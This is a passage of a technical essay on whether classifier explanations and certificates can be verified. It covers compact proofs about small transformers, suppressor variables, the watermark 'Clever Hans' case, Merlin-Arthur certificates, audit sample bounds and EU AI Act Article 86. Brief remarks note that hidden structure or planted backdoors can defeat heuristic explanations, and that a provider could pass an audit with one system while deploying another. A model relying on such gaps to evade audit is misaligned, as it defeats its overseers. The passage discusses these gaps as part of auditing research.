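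A fixed depth can still be large. For families of tests without finite VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove that a depth of d/(2γ²) × log(1/(2ε)) is enough for an error of ε. With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is several hundred levels, far too many for a person to read. The three cases are no help for binary features, because a tree that tests all 784 pixels of a black-and-white digit computes any classifier exactly. The theorem also does not cover how to find a good tree or how much computation that takes.

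### Short proofs about trained networks

If a network has no simple approximation, one can try to prove something about it by understanding its internal workings. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others did this for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each transformer had to return the largest number in a list. The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that give a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

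Running a network on every possible list takes about 2^40 operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the fact that the networks attend to the largest number. It groups the lists by their largest number, the runner-up and the last number, and assumes the worst case within each group. This takes about 2^25 operations, about 33,000 times fewer, and guarantees 98.45% accuracy. Proofs that analyse each path through the network separately take about 2^21 operations, but the best guarantees only 83%, and one of the most heavily simplified guarantees only 30%.

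The shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. This supports the view that what a guarantee requires depends on the individual network and on what people know about it. A network of the same size with random weights would lack the structure that these proofs use.

The experiment also shows why understanding a network may not be enough to prove a strong guarantee about it. A single pattern explains almost all of one matrix that controls the networks' attention. Its strength is about 7,440, compared with 15 for the next strongest pattern. The rest looks like noise, but proving with little compute that this noise never adds up to something harmful lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

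None of this effort is necessary to bound accuracy alone. Testing a typical network of this kind on 10,000 random lists would support a bound of about 98.7% with 95% confidence, without any understanding of how the network works. Proofs are worthwhile when a user needs certainty, or when the claim covers every input in a region, as a Lipschitz constant does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, doubts that such proofs can ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way a network's parts might interact, including ways that play no role in its behaviour. Each adds a worst-case error, and these errors accumulate. Proving that something has no hidden structure is hard in general. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, although all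 the evidence suggests they are.

ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These are based on the assumption that there is no further structure, and they are revised if someone points some out. For the transformers that find the largest number, they give estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

To measure how much an explanation explains, ARC adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the outputs, in bits. One example is a random-looking circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs adds one bit, for a total of 256. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces it to 23 and proves that the output is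 always TRUE. The circuit is thus much simpler than its class of circuits in general, but we can use this only after finding the pattern.

In larger networks, a heuristic explanation will often not be a proof, so its conclusion can be wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has found. This is a serious weakness when the classifier's provider has a reason to hide something. ARC expects to have to build its explanations alongside training, partly to account for planted backdoors.

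## Whether the certificate describes the classifier that decides

A valid certificate can fail to describe the classifier in use. The selected features may carry information about the true label or the classifier's output even if the classifier doesn't use them. Some classifiers also depend on features that carry no information about the label.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose a label y and noise n are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor records their sum, x1 = y + n, and another records only the noise, x2 = n. The classifier f = x1 − x2 then recovers the label every time. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from x1, although it is independent of the label.

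The four possible inputs are (2,1) and (0,−1), which have the label 1, and (0,1) and (−2,−1), which have the label −1. x1 alone determines the label when it is 2 or −2 but gives no information when it is 0, so it carries half a bit of information about the label. x2 alone carries none, and the two together carry one bit. The output always equals the label, so x2 alone carries no information about the output either. Yet changing x2 from −1 to 1 while x1 stays at 0 flips the output.

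*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model still needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

The table shows how several methods score x1 and x2 at the two inputs with label 1.

| Method | Scores at (2,1) | Scores at (0,−1) |
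|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0,0), or SHAP with marginal completion | 2 and −1 | 0 and 1 |
| SHAP with conditional completion | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Covariance of each feature with the output | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

At (0,−1), marginal SHAP gives the suppressor all the credit. Conditional SHAP still gives it half, because x2 reveals the label to anyone who knows that x1 = 0.

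*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such scores for normally distributed noise. If the noise in the informative feature x1 and the suppressor x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the best linear classifier gives x2 a weight of −c × s1/s2 times the weight of x1. With c = 0.8, s1 = 3 and s2 = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not remove the suppressor.

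Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So do two common checks on explanations, which delete or shuffle a feature and measure how much the classifier's performance drops. The methods that return zero, such as the covariance in the table, relate the output to one feature at a time across the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that Anchors also failed to reject suppressors, although it selects features for their precision.

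### Whether an explanation should flag them

Haufe and colleagues hold that debugging, scientific discovery and advice on interventions all require what they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features statistically associated with the label. None of the widely used methods above has it.

If the aim is to explain the model, a method should flag x2, because the model uses it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that explaining the model or explaining the data can be the right aim, depending on the application. In the paper's loan experiment, applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. This lowered the predicted risk of default far more when the rankings came from marginal SHAP than when they came from conditional SHAP, which gives credit to correlated features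 that the model may ignore. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did.

The reply is convincing for an audit of the model. If a clerk enters the wrong age, the patient's prediction changes, and an explanation that gave age a score of zero would hide this. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, but they object to what people infer from the list. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on sex, the score alone does not show whether the model uses sex as a predictor or subtracts the effect of sex from a biased test score so that its output no longer varies with sex.

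Much of the dispute is about what an intervention changes. When the source of the noise changes, x1 and x2 move together and f stays the same, but when someone edits x2 alone, f changes. A regulator who asks whether hiring decisions vary with sex across real applicants should look at features changing together, as they do when their source changes. One who asks whether altering the sex field on a form would alter the result should look at edits to that field alone.

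The statistical association property is also too strict for features that are informative only in combination. If y = x1 XOR x2 for two fair bits, neither bit alone is associated with y, although the two together determine it. A method with the property would have to give both bits a score of zero.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) face this problem in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear function to the classifier near an input and then relates each feature to that function's output. They use this output instead of the true label because relating features to the label would explain the task, not the model.

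In the example, y is the sign of s1 × s2, and the classifier's inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where s1, s2 and d are independent normal variables. PatternLocal gives x3 a score of zero and gives x1 and x2 nonzero scores, which is sensible. But each of x1 and x2 is also independent of y on its own, so the property would rule out their nonzero scores too.

The proof that x3 gets exactly zero is also weak because it uses the covariances of the whole dataset in place of those near the input. In a very small neighbourhood, the data spread about equally in every direction and the covariances between features vanish. PatternLocal then returns a multiple of the gradient, and the gradient includes the suppressor.

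### The horse and the source tag

The best-known case of a classifier ignoring an informative feature comes from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from Flickr, and the horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that a successful classifier recognised horses by this watermark. When they removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a car, the classifier returned "horse".

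Suppose that half of all photographs show horses, that a fifth of the horse photographs carry the tag, and that a classifier returns "horse" only if it finds the tag. The outline of a horse then has a precision of 1 for the label "horse" but only 0.2 for the output "horse". The classifier never uses the outline, yet the outline carries 0.11 bits of information about the output, compared with one bit about the label. If every horse photograph had the tag, the outline would carry one bit about the output too, and no statistic computed from unaltered photographs could show whether the classifier uses the outline or the tag.

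Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the classifier to the pixels. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) tested whether the resulting map shows what the model has learned. They trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs: one with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with a watermark on half of each, and one without watermarks. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark, since their ROC AUC fell from 0.92 on similar data to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

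The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and two variants of LRP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

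Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to visible structure. This is slightly too strong, because the watermark also affected networks trained without watermarks. Their ROC AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark, so the methods were right to assign some importance to that area. The measure also discards the sign of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark pushed the output towards "dog". Still, a map that highlights a source tag is weak evidence that the classifier has learned to rely on the tag, and the edited photographs are much stronger evidence.

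### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed an early test of whether a map depends on the classifier. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compares the maps before and after. Maps from the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided Backprop stayed much the same even when the upper layers were random. A method whose maps ignore the upper layers cannot explain how the network chooses a class.

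Later work explained some of the failures and criticized the test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt and colleagues, 2020) showed that several methods lose the information from the upper layers as they pass scores backwards. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that units with large activations in the lower layers tend to influence the output even when the layers above are random. A correct map should therefore change only partly, and a method shouldn't rank higher just because its maps change more.

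Passing the test also proves little. The gradient of x1 − x2 consists of the weights, so it passes perfectly, yet it attributes as much importance to the suppressor as to the informative feature. The test is more informative when applied to certificates. A proof that a horse's outline predicts the true label stays valid however the network's weights change, so it cannot be about that network.

### Information about the label or the decision

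In the abstract of the Merlin-Arthur paper, Wäldchen and colleagues promise a bound on the information between the features and the classification decision. In the theorems, however, they measure information about the true class. In the fish-and-fruit images, the trout determines the decision completely but carries no information about the true class. Arthur answers −1 to any fish, so both images with a trout get that answer, although one of them belongs to class 1.

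The trout is a good explanation of why the system answered −1, but it provides no evidence that −1 is the right answer. The bound addresses only whether an explanation provides such evidence.

The proofs do not depend on where the classes come from, as long as each input has exactly one, so the decisions of an existing classifier F can replace the labels. The completeness rate then measures how often Arthur can reproduce F's decision from Merlin's features, and the test needs no human labels. The certificate shows how well the features predict F's decisions, but not whether F uses those features. If every horse photograph had a source tag, Merlin could show the horse's outline and Arthur could reproduce every decision, even if F used only the tag.

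A bound for labels may not hold for decisions either. As with a tree that approximates a network, labels and decisions can rarely disagree overall but often disagree among the inputs that share a feature. If F is 95% accurate and a feature occurs in 10% of inputs, the feature's precision can differ by up to 0.5 between labels and decisions.

These problems can remain even when Arthur himself makes the decision. He sees only the selected features, so he cannot see a source tag outside them. But Merlin sees the whole photograph and can let the tag determine which features he sends, much as his choice of patch signals the class in the code for boats and islands.

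Nobody knows the correct class of a new input in advance, so a Merlin who searches each input for features that support the correct class would have to search once for every class. With two classes, searching for features that support the wrong class is Morgana's task. If this search succeeds no more often than hers did in testing, Arthur accepts the correct class and rejects the wrong one on at least 1 − ε_c − ε_s of inputs, which is 93% for a completeness error (ε_c) of 5% and a soundness error (ε_s) of 2%.

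### What an outsider can verify

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem concerns an auditor who sees only a provider's decisions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the model there. Anchors fits this description directly, and gradients and LIME fit it implicitly, but SHAP does not. An explanation fails if the simple classifier disagrees with the model on at least a fraction γ of the real inputs in its region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations fail.

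The number of cases she needs depends on λ, the smallest share of real inputs that any region covers. The lower bound makes the following assumptions:

- The auditor receives random inputs with their decisions and explanations, and cannot query the model herself.
- She wants an accurate estimate, with tolerances below 1/48 for both γ and the share of failures.
- γ is below 1/3, λ is smaller than the square of the tolerance for the share of failures, and the data distribution meets a mild technical condition.

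Any auditing method that uses fewer than roughly 1/λ cases will, for some classifier and explainer, give a wrong estimate with probability at least 1/3. This holds even if every explanation is a box in which the class is supposedly constant.

Suppose the features are independent and each region covers a fifth of every feature's range. For tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proof imply that about 1,000 cases are too few with ten features, and 2.8 billion are too few with twenty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an auditing method for which a number of cases proportional to 1/λ is enough, apart from factors that depend on the tolerances, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

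Making the regions larger doesn't always help. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere has a different class from the other two. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all data. For d = 20, that fraction is less than one in a billion.

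The lower bound is a worst-case result, and it no longer applies once the auditor can choose her own queries. She can then estimate the disagreement in a region with a few hundred evaluations, but she needs a data model to supply realistic inputs from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could establish trust, and that groups of users could never do so from decisions and explanations alone. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and they could still mislead in other ways.

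The proposal that auditors run their own Morgana gives them this kind of access. The auditor needs real inputs with their classes and must be able to show Arthur any features she likes, but she doesn't need his weights. She constructs the attacks herself, so she doesn't have to wait for two similar cases to turn up.

The auditor still has to audit the system that makes the decisions. A company could show her an Arthur that passes the audit and use another classifier for its applicants. Comparing the two on past cases helps. If Merlin and Arthur reproduce all of 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, with 95% confidence they would disagree with the company's classifier on at most 0.03% of cases from the same source. But two systems can agree on ordinary inputs and still use different features, as with the source tag. To rule this out, the auditor has to verify that the company acts on Arthur's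 answers.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system, bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Annex III includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and admission to education, but Article 86 excludes those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

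Such a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where EU or national law provides an exception, or where other EU law already grants it.

The article requires neither feature scores nor a proof that an explanation is correct. But it refers to the decision taken, so a certificate that certain features predict the true label would not satisfy a request. A suppressor could well count as a main element if changing it would have reversed the decision. Günther and colleagues' doubts about current local explanations extend to this article, but the courts have not yet settled what "meaningful" requires.

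Article 86 also gives the person no right to query the system, which leaves her in the position of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's weakest auditor. The Act reserves deeper access for authorities. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can obtain documentation and datasets and, under stricter conditions, source code.

Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, July 2026). For systems listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter than those duties, so postponing them need not postpone the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.
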